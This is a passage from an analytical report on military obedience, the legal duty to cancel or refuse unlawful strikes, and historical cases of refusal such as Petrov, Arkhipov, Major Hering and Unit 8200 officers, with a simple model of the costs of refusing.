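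Milgram's participants had good reason to think they were hurting an innocent person, whereas the crews in Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul believed they were attacking fighters. Obedience could explain the crews' errors only if orders affect how carefully people examine what they are doing.

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues let volunteers give another participant a mildly painful shock in return for a little money. Sometimes the volunteers chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. Participants swapped roles, so everyone knew the shocks were real. A tone followed each key press, and the volunteers estimated the delay between the two. People usually judge this delay to be shorter after a voluntary action than after an involuntary movement, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect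 measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions.

The volunteers judged the delay to be longer when they were following orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. Both results suggest that an order makes people feel less like the author of what they do. In *Only Giving Orders?* (2018), Caspar and colleagues found a similar effect in the people who gave the orders. When one person authorises a strike and another carries it out, it is possible that neither feels fully responsible.

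In *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing* (2020), Caspar and colleagues tested military personnel. Junior cadets and privates showed a reduced sense of agency even when they could choose freely, which the researchers linked to working in a strict hierarchy. More senior officer cadets showed a stronger sense of agency. Training officers to take responsibility may therefore counteract the reduction, but the study compared different people at one point in time, so those who reach the later years of officer training may have differed from the start.

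Judging a delay is also very different from judging a target. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) reports the same shortening of perceived time when people only watched a virtual hand press a button, so the measure may not capture agency at all. None of these experiments tested whether a soldier under orders is less likely to notice a child on a screen.

### Cuts to civilian-protection and legal staff

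After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon began building an organisation that could counter this pressure. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, placed specialists in military commands and required forces to counter confirmation bias when identifying targets. Congress wrote the centre into law the same year.

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, reversed much of this. By that March, the Pentagon was reportedly planning to close the centre and the policy office for civilian harm. The specialists in the commands could not veto strikes, but their job was to ask who else might be in a building. Only one of them reportedly remains at Central Command, so staff who plan hundreds of strikes a day will often have no specialist to consult.

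In February 2025, Hegseth also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He told reporters he did not want the lawyers to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". That September, he told generals and admirals that the Pentagon would "untie the hands of our warfighters". The same month, the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

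Hegseth argues that cautious lawyers and restrictive rules put American troops at risk. A rule that makes soldiers hesitate can get them killed, and the president and defense secretary are entitled to choose their senior advisers. But dismissing the most senior lawyers may change what the remaining lawyers expect to happen if they object, even though the law they apply stays the same. A lawyer who has seen superiors removed for supposedly being roadblocks has a reason to express doubts more softly, much as the gunship crew did at Kunduz.

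There is little public evidence on whether this has happened. In November 2025, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command had objected to the legality of strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers with knowledge of the operation had raised concerns. If the report is right, at least one lawyer still objected months after the dismissals, though the objection did not stop the strikes.

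Nobody has established that either set of changes caused the strike on the school in Minab. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch credited US forces with improving their targeting in recent years, partly through teams that advised on the civilian environment. It said that a loss of oversight, if there was one, would suggest that those safeguards had broken down. The errors in Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul all came before the cuts, and the Kabul strike happened before the centre existed. The cuts removed a remedy that had operated only briefly, so it is hard to know how well it would have worked.

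### Discipline as a restraint

Armies also use hierarchy to limit violence. Soldiers who are frightened, angry or grieving for a friend may want to shoot when their orders forbid it. If soldiers felt free to follow their own judgement, some would refuse orders to attack, but others would attack people their commander wanted to spare.

Afghanistan offers some evidence that senior commanders can encourage restraint. In July 2009, the commander of international forces there, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a directive restricting air strikes likely to endanger civilians. The United Nations counted 359 civilian deaths from air attacks in 2009 and 171 in 2010, even though the number of foreign troops had risen. Other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall. Holder notes that the attack in Uruzgan went against the directive's intention. Arguably, then, the main failing in that attack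 was that the people involved did not follow McChrystal's lead closely enough.

Junior leaders can pass on restraint as well. *Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training During Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011) studied a US Army brigade in Iraq whose leaders taught ethics to the soldiers directly below them. The share of soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%. Both measures were self-reported, and the study had no untrained comparison group over the same period, so the training may not account for the whole change.

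The Kunduz hospital attack also supports the case for hierarchy. The ground commander's orders violated his superiors' guidance on the use of force, and no senior commander knew about the attack until the hospital was in ruins. Closer supervision might have prevented it, if supervisors had checked the target against the list of protected sites.

However, discipline restrains soldiers only as far as their orders do. The 9th Infantry Division's units in Vietnam were responding to their commanders when they reported so many enemy dead. In Gaza, the Israeli officers who approved junior suspects as targets after checking little more than their sex said the army had authorised them to do so.

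## When the law permits or requires refusal

An attack can be unlawful even if the army has permitted it, and that permission only sometimes excuses the person who carries it out. Two sets of rules matter to an operator who has doubts about an attack. The rules on attacks determine when someone has to stop one, and the rules on orders determine when a soldier has to disobey and when obedience is a defence in court.

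### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. The same applies if the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

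This wording does not identify who must stop the attack. Paragraph 2(a), which contains the duty to verify targets, is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so one could argue that the whole paragraph concerns only planners and commanders. Switzerland took a similar view when it ratified the Protocol in 1982, declaring that paragraph 2 bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit. It withdrew the declaration in 2005.

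The better reading is that paragraph 2(b) also binds the person at the console. A mistake may become visible only in the last minutes, after the planners have finished, when a pilot sees a bus beside the fuel depot, for example. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the duty primarily to the people carrying out the attack. Under Britain's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, soldiers who have no discretion and merely follow orders must likewise stop if the target turns out to be one they may not attack.

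A duty to stop when an error "becomes apparent" does not oblige anyone to look for the error. A crew that receives only coordinates could comply with it and still destroy a school. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target. A staff officer who chooses names from a list produced by software is arguably deciding on an attack, and so has a duty to verify as well as a duty to stop. So does an air-defence operator with authority to fire. The image analysts in Florida who reported children near the vehicles in Uruzgan could not cancel the strike and could only pass on what they saw.

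The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. The ICRC regards the duty to cancel as customary law, which binds all states. Its wording of the customary rule is more cautious than the Protocol's, requiring each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. That wording allows for weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

### Obedience as a defence

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, ruled out superior orders as a defence, though judges could take them into account when sentencing. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is a little more generous. Under Article 33, an order can excuse a crime only if all of these conditions hold:

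- the person had a legal obligation to obey
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence of superior orders is available only for war crimes. Operators cannot use it if they knew the order was unlawful, even if nobody else would have noticed, or if they missed an illegality that any ordinary soldier would have seen.

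The best-known account of what "manifestly" means comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, the first day of Israel's invasion of Sinai, Israeli border police shot dead about 50 Arab citizens of Israel at the village of Kafr Qasim. The army had announced a 5 p.m. curfew so late that villagers working elsewhere could not have known about it. The battalion commander had ordered his men to shoot anyone outside after that time, and they killed people on their way home from work.

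In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the men. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it "like a black flag". The illegality must be obvious from the order itself to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt, not just to a legal expert. Under this test, an Israeli soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order but is expected to obey one that is less obviously unlawful, and can then cite that order as a defence. The longest sentence was 17 years, but all eight men were free by 1960. The brigade commander was tried separately and paid a token fine.

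### The risk of refusing under US law

Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, military courts are to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and it is disobeyed "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order can bring five years in prison, or the death penalty in time of war.

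Under American military law, a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, convicted of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, lost an appeal on this ground in 1973.

| The order | If the operator obeys | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | An offence, even if the operator sincerely thought the order illegal |
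| Unlawful, but not obviously so | A defence, unless the operator knew | No offence, provided a military judge later agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Obviously criminal | No defence | No offence, because refusal is a duty |

In the middle row, the law makes obeying much safer than refusing, because an operator who obeys can rely on the order, while one who refuses needs a judge to agree months later.

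### Doubts about facts

An operator is more likely to doubt that a building is the right target than to think an order is a crime. The table is a poor guide to doubts about the target. An order to strike a naval base is lawful on its face, and nothing in a set of coordinates would make it manifestly unlawful. If the base has become a school, the operator cannot learn that from the order.

An order based on a mistake may be lawful, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who took every feasible precaution and was still mistaken has broken no rule. An operator who refused that commander's order on a hunch could in principle have disobeyed a lawful order, even if the hunch was right. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge an operator whose hunch proved correct, but the operator cannot know beforehand that it will.

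The position changes when the operator has evidence of an error. If the screen shows children in a playground, the error is apparent and the operator has to stop, whatever the order was. The rules on orders offer little guidance when the operator has more than a hunch but the error is not yet apparent. The operator can report the doubt and ask for a check, which is not disobedience unless a superior has already ordered the strike to go ahead without one.

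The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an operator who honestly believed the building was a base did not intend to attack a school. Such an operator doesn't need the defence of superior orders in Article 33. The law on orders therefore gives operators a strong reason to refuse atrocities but much less reason to investigate an ordinary doubt.

### An order to fire on shipwrecked survivors

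The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal one. In 1918 a German submarine sank the hospital ship Llandovery Castle and then fired on the lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. They had argued that they were following their captain's orders, but the court held that everyone knew such killing was forbidden.

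An operator ordered to attack shipwrecked survivors must refuse. The order is illegal because the survivors are in the water and not fighting, and the operator can usually see both facts on the screen. Survivors lose protection if they resume hostile acts, but clinging to wreckage is not a hostile act.

In September 2025, the Trump administration began lethal strikes on boats that it said were smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. In the first attack, on 2 September, the military reportedly struck the boat a second time to kill survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the second strike and acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. If the wreck was the target, the survivors' deaths would count as incidental harm, which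 someone had to weigh against the value of destroying a boat that was already disabled. It is hard to see how that value could justify killing them.

An operator would have found the first strike harder to judge. The administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and Justice Department lawyers reportedly wrote a classified opinion supporting the strikes. Many outside experts rejected the argument. If there was no armed conflict, the military had no wartime right to kill smugglers, and the first strike was unlawful too. But an operator who was told that government lawyers had approved the campaign could not have determined whether there was one. Shooting survivors is illegal whether or not there is an armed conflict.

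### An order to strike a target with an old file

Suppose a staff officer notices that nobody has confirmed a target for seven years. That gap means someone still has to do the verification that Article 57 requires, though it does not prove that the target is civilian. If the target is a fixed building and there is time for another look, the check is feasible, and whoever decides on the attack has to make sure it happens.

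The Protocol also requires people to presume, when in doubt, that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. People can apply this presumption only if they know or suspect that the place is a school, so it would have helped little in Minab, where the target file described the building as part of a base.

According to *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026), failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. But a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that those responsible intended to attack civilians or knowingly accepted the risk, which could make the failure a crime. Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks the failures in Minab were so plain that the people who prepared the strike would struggle to deny such intent or knowledge.

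That conclusion may be too strong for some of the people involved. If the commanders received warnings about old intelligence and bypassed them, as CNN's sources said, there is a serious argument that they accepted a risk. An analyst who trusted the database may only have been careless. The crew that launched the missiles had no way of knowing the file's age unless someone told them. Courts also disagree about whether accepting a risk is enough to convict. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The UN mission's finding of recklessness in Minab might therefore support a conviction in one court but not in another.

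If a superior answers the staff officer's question with "strike it anyway", the order falls in the middle row of the table. Skipping a feasible check breaches the duty to verify, but a military judge may not find the order patently criminal. The officer has a much stronger case for refusing if recent imagery shows a painted sports field, because the officer can then point to evidence about the building as well as the skipped check.

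### An order to strike a person scored 80 out of 100

A person may lawfully be attacked for being a fighter or while taking a direct part in the fighting, but a score alone is not a legal ground for attack. The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status, and the Pentagon's manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. Neither document sets a percentage at which doubt ends. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information.

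The operator first has to know whether a score of 80 means that 80% of people with that score are fighters, or only that the person resembles known fighters more than most people do. An operator who cannot find out has little basis for a reasonable belief about the individual. Even when the meaning of the score is clear, the operator needs evidence about that particular person, such as what he has done or who was using his phone on the day of the engagement.

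Even a score that gives the correct probability that someone is a fighter creates a difficulty. Suppose 80% of people scored 80 are fighters, and an officer approves ten of them as targets without further checks. On average, two of the ten will be civilians, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is a civilian is about 89%. The officer can plausibly say that each approval was meant to hit a fighter. But the commander who set the threshold and ordered staff to approve everyone above it knew that the policy would almost certainly kill civilians by mistake.

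The law has not settled whether that knowledge amounts to intent. Criminal law mostly examines one attack at a time, which favors the officer over the people on the list. The duty to verify is easier to apply. If a soldier could have checked each name in half an hour, an order to approve each one after 20 seconds because of its score is very hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify the target. It is much less certain that an ordinary soldier would recognize that order as manifestly unlawful, especially if every colleague is following it.

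### An order to strike with no time to check

Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide whether an object is a missile cannot make a telephone call that takes a minute, and the law does not require it to. The crew must still use the time and information it has. Checking the altitude, for example, is feasible if it is on the screen and takes two seconds to read.

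The duty to stop also applies to a supervisor watching an automatic system, who must intervene if it becomes apparent that the target is an airliner. But if the system has mislabelled the target and the supervisor has only ten seconds and no other source of information, the error may not become apparent. Refusing to fire would then be lawful only if the crew's orders allowed it.

A shortage of time does not excuse skipping a check when headquarters created the shortage. If staff could check a warehouse tomorrow, the check is feasible, and the Protocol makes no exception for a quota of targets that commanders chose. The legal fault lies mainly with the commander who set the pace, but a reviewer who decides on attacks cannot use the backlog as an excuse either, and has reason to send the file back for the check.

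### Refusal on grounds of conscience

German courts have recognised another ground for refusal, which does not require the order to be manifestly unlawful. In 2003, Major Florian Pfaff of the German armed forces refused to work on a military software project because he feared it could support the American-led war in Iraq, which he thought illegal. According to FIfF (2005), a German association of computer professionals, he faced a military court case, a psychiatric examination and a demotion.

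On 21 June 2005, the Federal Administrative Court acquitted the major of disobedience. According to Baudisch (2006), in *Germany v. N*, the court had serious doubts about the legality of the war and of Germany's part in it. Because of these doubts, the major's constitutional freedom of conscience required his superiors to offer him other work, unconnected with a war he reasonably believed to be illegal. According to Hebeler, in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, this was the first decision to hold that an order can be non-binding because carrying it out would violate a soldier's conscience.

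Pfaff worked far from any weapon, and he did not have to prove that his software would help to kill anyone. A person who reviews targets is much more closely connected to the harm. But the ruling protects the soldier's conscience rather than the target, since a colleague can approve the same file an hour after the reviewer moves to other duties. The remedy also works only when there is time to reassign someone, as there is in a project lasting months but not in an air-defence engagement.

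The German defence ministry was uneasy about the decision. Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) reports that the ministry issued internal guidance meant to minimise the effect of such refusals on readiness while still respecting freedom of conscience. American soldiers have no comparable right. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

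### The US dispute over illegal orders

On 18 November 2025, with the boat strikes under way and National Guard troops deployed in American cities, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services released a video addressed to people in those services. "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," said Mark Kelly, a senator and retired Navy captain. He was right about the law, but he understated the duty in the case of obviously criminal orders, which troops must refuse. The video did not identify any specific orders, and critics complained that this left troops to guess which ones it meant.

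President Trump called it seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could lower his retirement rank and pay. Hegseth accused him of describing lawful operations as illegal and of advising troops to refuse related orders. The censure also covered Kelly's other public statements. After reports of the second strike on 2 September, Kelly had told CNN that killing survivors seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused to do it. In February 2026, prosecutors sought criminal charges against all six lawmakers, but a grand jury declined to indict them.

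Kelly sued, and in February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment, finding that Kelly was likely to win on free-speech grounds. The government appealed, and OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) quotes Hegseth's reply to the ruling: "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain.'"

At the appeal hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, while the third appeared sympathetic to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). Much of the argument concerned whether Kelly had encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. "He never did say those words," Judge Cornelia Pillard told the government's lawyer, as quoted in Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly*. The appeals court had not ruled by June, and the hearing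 was the latest entry in Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026).

Both sides accept that troops may refuse illegal orders, but they disagree about who may tell troops that a current operation is illegal. Leon did not decide whether the boat strikes were lawful or whether anyone who took part should have refused.

Leon's ruling also offers little protection to an operator who is still serving. He relied on the difference between retired and serving personnel, and accepted that a serving member's speech loses its constitutional protection if it undermines the chain of command. He cited Parker v. Levy, the 1974 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who had urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. A drone operator may therefore risk prosecution for telling the rest of the squadron that the whole campaign is illegal and that they should refuse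 to fly, even if the operator has a duty to refuse an order to fire on survivors.

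## Whether an operator can refuse in practice

An operator with a legal duty to refuse may still have no workable way of doing so. A refusal saves a wrongly chosen target only if five things happen:

- The operator comes to doubt the target.
- The console or the procedure offers a way to hold fire, abort or send the target back.
- The operator has time to use it.
- The operator accepts what refusing will cost.
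- The refusal stops the strike instead of passing it to someone else.

The crews who launched missiles at the school in Minab probably never reached the first step. Even if someone in the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had doubted the label, the crew would probably have failed at the third step.

A refusal needs all five steps to succeed, so modest weaknesses in each can prevent most refusals. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, operators would save about 33% of wrongly chosen targets. Training that made them doubt every one of those targets would raise the figure only to 41%.

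The second step is easiest with a human in the loop, because an operator who merely hesitates has already held fire.

### Quiet refusal and open disobedience

Most operators who hold back a strike can do so without openly disobeying an order. They have several milder options, each with its own weakness.

| What the operator does | Likely cost to the operator | How the strike can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
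| Asks for another look | A delay and some impatience | Someone gives a reassuring answer |
| Reports no positive identification | Little, if the report is honest | Someone else claims to have identified the target |
| Sends the file back for more checks | A lower count of approved targets | Another reviewer approves the same file |
| Openly declines to carry out the order | Removal from the post, or prosecution | A commander gives the job to another crew |

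Reporting no positive identification is often the best of these options. Where the rules of engagement require identification, an operator who makes this report is following the commander's own orders, and anyone who still wants the strike has to produce evidence. A question is easier to dismiss. The gunship crew at Kunduz asked at least seven questions and fired on the hospital after getting answers.

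Senior officers also tend to prefer quiet forms of refusal. Robert Kehler is a retired general who led US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports his view that an officer who receives an unexplained launch order from the president should first say "we need more information" rather than "no". The officer would still have to refuse if the order proved illegal.

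### When refusing is worth the cost

A simple model shows how a penalty changes an operator's choice. All its numbers are invented. Let p be the operator's probability that the target is wrong. Striking a wrong target costs 100, and missing a lawful one costs 20. An operator who approves the strike expects a loss of 100p, while one who refuses expects a loss of 20(1 − p). Refusing is better when

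100p > 20(1 − p), or p > 17%.

Now add a personal penalty, c, for refusing, and a chance, s, that the refusal actually stops the strike. The operator pays the penalty either way, but the refusal does some good only if it works. Refusing is then worth it when

s × (120p − 20) > c.

| Form of refusal | Penalty (c) | Chance of stopping the strike (s) | Worth it when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, without a penalty | 0 | 100% | 17% |
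| Open, with a penalty | 30 | 100% | 42% |
| Open, but others may carry out the strike | 30 | 30% | Never |
| A request for another look | 3 | 30% | 25% |

In the third row, even if the operator is certain that the target is wrong, the expected harm prevented by refusing (30) only equals the operator's personal loss (30).

The penalty also leads operators to approve strikes that their commander would want refused. If the commander weighs mistaken strikes and mistaken refusals as the operator does, strikes with more than a 17% chance of being wrong should not go ahead. But an operator who faces the penalty will approve strikes with up to a 42% chance. If superiors punished only the refusals that proved mistaken, the operator's threshold would fall to 33%.

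The last row shows why a quiet request can be sensible even though it often fails. If an open refusal always works but carries a penalty of 30, the request is the better choice when the operator's doubt is between 25% and about 49%. Above that, open refusal is better.

In air defence, missing a real target can be as harmful as a wrongful shot. If both harms score 100, refusing is the better choice only when the probability that the shot would be wrongful is above 50%. A penalty of 30 for refusing raises that threshold to 65%.

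The model puts a career and strangers' lives on the same scale, a comparison many people would reject. Some operators would refuse whatever the consequences for themselves, because they do not want to be the one who kills an innocent person, even if somebody else then does it. Operators also rarely know p, and the pressures that discourage refusal can lower their estimate of it.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

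Some of the best-known refusals involve nuclear weapons. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported US missile launches, eventually five. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false.

Petrov's training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so a launch of a few missiles seemed strange, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). The satellite system was also fairly new, and he did not fully trust it. Neither reason proved the alarm was false. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut" in an interview quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

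Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by WGBH, said that Petrov's protocols required him to report the attack, and suggested that a nuclear war would have followed. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disputes this on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it to himself. At least three levels of command stood between his centre and a decision. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning alone. Its leaders might have issued a preliminary command to prepare for retaliation, but would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing.

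Podvig makes a good case that Petrov was not the only barrier to war, though his confidence about what the leadership would have done rests on Soviet plans that no real attack tested. He accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov needed courage to contradict the system, because its designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

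Petrov's job included giving his own assessment, so unlike many operators, he could dispute the machine's warning without disobeying anyone. In 2004 he said that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism", according to Russia Matters.

### Vasily Arkhipov, 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped dissuade him, though witnesses and later accounts disagree about how.

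The most famous version comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit. He said that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while B-59 was still submerged, shouting that they would die but sink the Americans. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Retellings often turn this consultation into a formal vote in which Arkhipov withheld his consent. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that published Orlov's text in translation, calls his depiction of the order "controversial".

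Other officers said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low overhead, firing tracer rounds and dropping blinding flares. Savitsky believed he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo. Arkhipov, who was still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

Even these accounts differ. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said that the signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly and his order never reached the torpedo officer. The National Security Archive (2022) reports this from a 2012 interview. In Peace News's account, which draws on the historian Serhii Plokhy, Savitsky reached the control room and gave the order there. The signals officer got stuck behind him and so was still in place to acknowledge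 an American apology for the aircraft's behaviour.

None of these witnesses saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, a 1997 conference talk, he left out his own role. He said only that a commander in Savitsky's position could have dived and assumed that the war had begun. He was also unhappy that a journalist had revealed the incident.

Savitsky therefore probably considered using the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him, but the evidence does not establish that Arkhipov cast a lone vote against nuclear war. In the version with the aircraft, Arkhipov helped by noticing the signal lamp and correcting the captain's mistake. As a senior officer from outside the submarine's crew, he could also contradict Savitsky more easily than a junior sailor could. Once Savitsky changed his mind, nobody else on board was going to fire the torpedo.

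### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles. He never refused an order, but after a class he asked the instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*. Hering had assumed that there must be checks to stop one person from ordering a launch on a whim.

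The Air Force took him off the course. He appealed for two years, arguing that his oath as an officer bound him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force replied that he had no "need to know" how anyone established that a launch order was lawful. He had to leave the service just as he was expecting a promotion, and became a long-distance lorry driver.

Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by a writer who dedicated a book to Hering, reports that Hering later regretted the lost promotion and missed flying, but would ask the question again. He said he had felt shame even though he thought he had acted properly.

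The Air Force had reason to worry about crews who stop to assess the president's mental state. They may not launch in time, and nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that crews will launch when ordered. But Hering asked his question in a classroom, where answering it would not have delayed a launch. Other trainees could conclude that even asking about the safeguards might end a career.

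His superiors had similar worries. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon, who was behaving erratically. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would not have been obliged to follow Schlesinger's instruction.

### How missile crews can outvote a refusal

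If Hering had finished his training and later refused to turn his key, the missiles might have launched anyway. The Air Force groups its Minuteman missiles into squadrons of 50, each with five launch crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys together, the crew sends one "vote" to the missiles, and votes from two crews launch them. "One crew can't launch by themselves", an Air Force officer explains in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

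This rule prevents a rogue crew from starting a war, but it also lets two obedient crews overrule three that refuse. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three complete crews. Since each vote needs both officers in a crew, four refusals from four different crews would be enough to stop the launch.

How much a refusal achieves depends on the launch procedure. Suppose each of the squadron's ten officers had a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average, three would refuse, but the squadron would still launch about 80% of the time. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people, including the captain. If all four had to agree, nobody could replace them, and each had the same independent 30% chance of refusing, the launch would go ahead only 24% of the time.

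Missile crews would also struggle at the first step, because in an underground bunker they would not know why the president had given the order or whether the country was under attack. They can check whether the codes are genuine, but not whether the order is lawful. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the officers at the command centre that receives the president's order, and probably the head of Strategic Command, would know enough to refuse.

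Even a general's refusal to carry out a nuclear launch order might come too late. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) explains that the Pentagon's war room normally sends the order straight to the launch crews. Strategic Command gets it at the same time and could try to cancel it, but the cancellation would almost certainly arrive after the launch. Blair, a former launch officer, adds that the generals who promised to refuse an illegal order did not explain what they would count as illegal.

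A president with more time could replace the person who refused. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that if a commander kept resisting, "you either get a new secretary of defense or get a new commander" (Common Dreams, 2017). One argument for allowing this is that a general who can veto the president's lawful order has taken control of nuclear weapons from an elected leader. Blair thinks disobedience is an unreliable safeguard that would undermine civilian control if it did work.

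### An Israeli lieutenant who withheld intelligence

Israeli cases are closer to the work of targeting staff. In January 2003, after a double suicide bombing killed more than 20 people in Tel Aviv, the Israeli military planned to bomb an office of the Palestinian movement Fatah in Nablus. A lieutenant in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, had to identify the building and find out how many people were likely to be inside, whereas Israeli officers usually had to locate particular suspects. The lieutenant concluded that the aim was to kill whoever was there and withheld the intelligence.

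The air force abandoned the raid, according to a Guardian report that Waskow reprints in *The Torah of Obeying/Disobeying Orders*. Israel National News reports that the lieutenant eventually passed on the information, but too late for it to be used.

He completed all five steps. The request itself gave him reason for doubt, and the planners needed something from him that nobody else supplied in time. A military tribunal rejected his argument that the order was illegal and moved him to another post. The army confirmed to The Irish Times (*Israeli soldier foils attack on Palestinians*) that it had removed an officer for disobeying a direct order. The Guardian attributed his fairly light punishment to support from junior officers, who cited the law that followed the Kafr Qasim massacre.

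Senior officers said he should have raised his concerns with a superior. They were partly right, because acting secretly prevented anyone from checking his suspicion, which might have been wrong. But an objection would also have given his superiors time to assign someone else. The unit's commanders went further, arguing that it is not intelligence officers' role to decide what is legal, which would leave the person best placed to notice who is in a building with no say in whether to bomb it.

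### Refusing in a letter

In September 2014, 43 reservists from the same Israeli intelligence unit wrote to the prime minister and military chiefs that they would refuse to take part in actions against Palestinians, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israeli intelligence reservists decry treatment of Palestinians* (2014). The letter cited a "moral duty to act", according to the Institute for Palestine Studies, and objected largely to surveillance of people living under occupation.

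The Israeli military called the Unit 8200 reservists' refusal a publicity stunt by a small fringe, according to The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians*. It dismissed all 43 of them in January 2015 (Lappin, 2015, *IDF Dismisses Unit 8200 Reservists Who Refused To Serve in Palestinian Territories*). Dismissal took little from them that they had not already given up, but it could deter colleagues who wanted to stay. Their refusal was also not directed at a particular strike, and other people could do their work.

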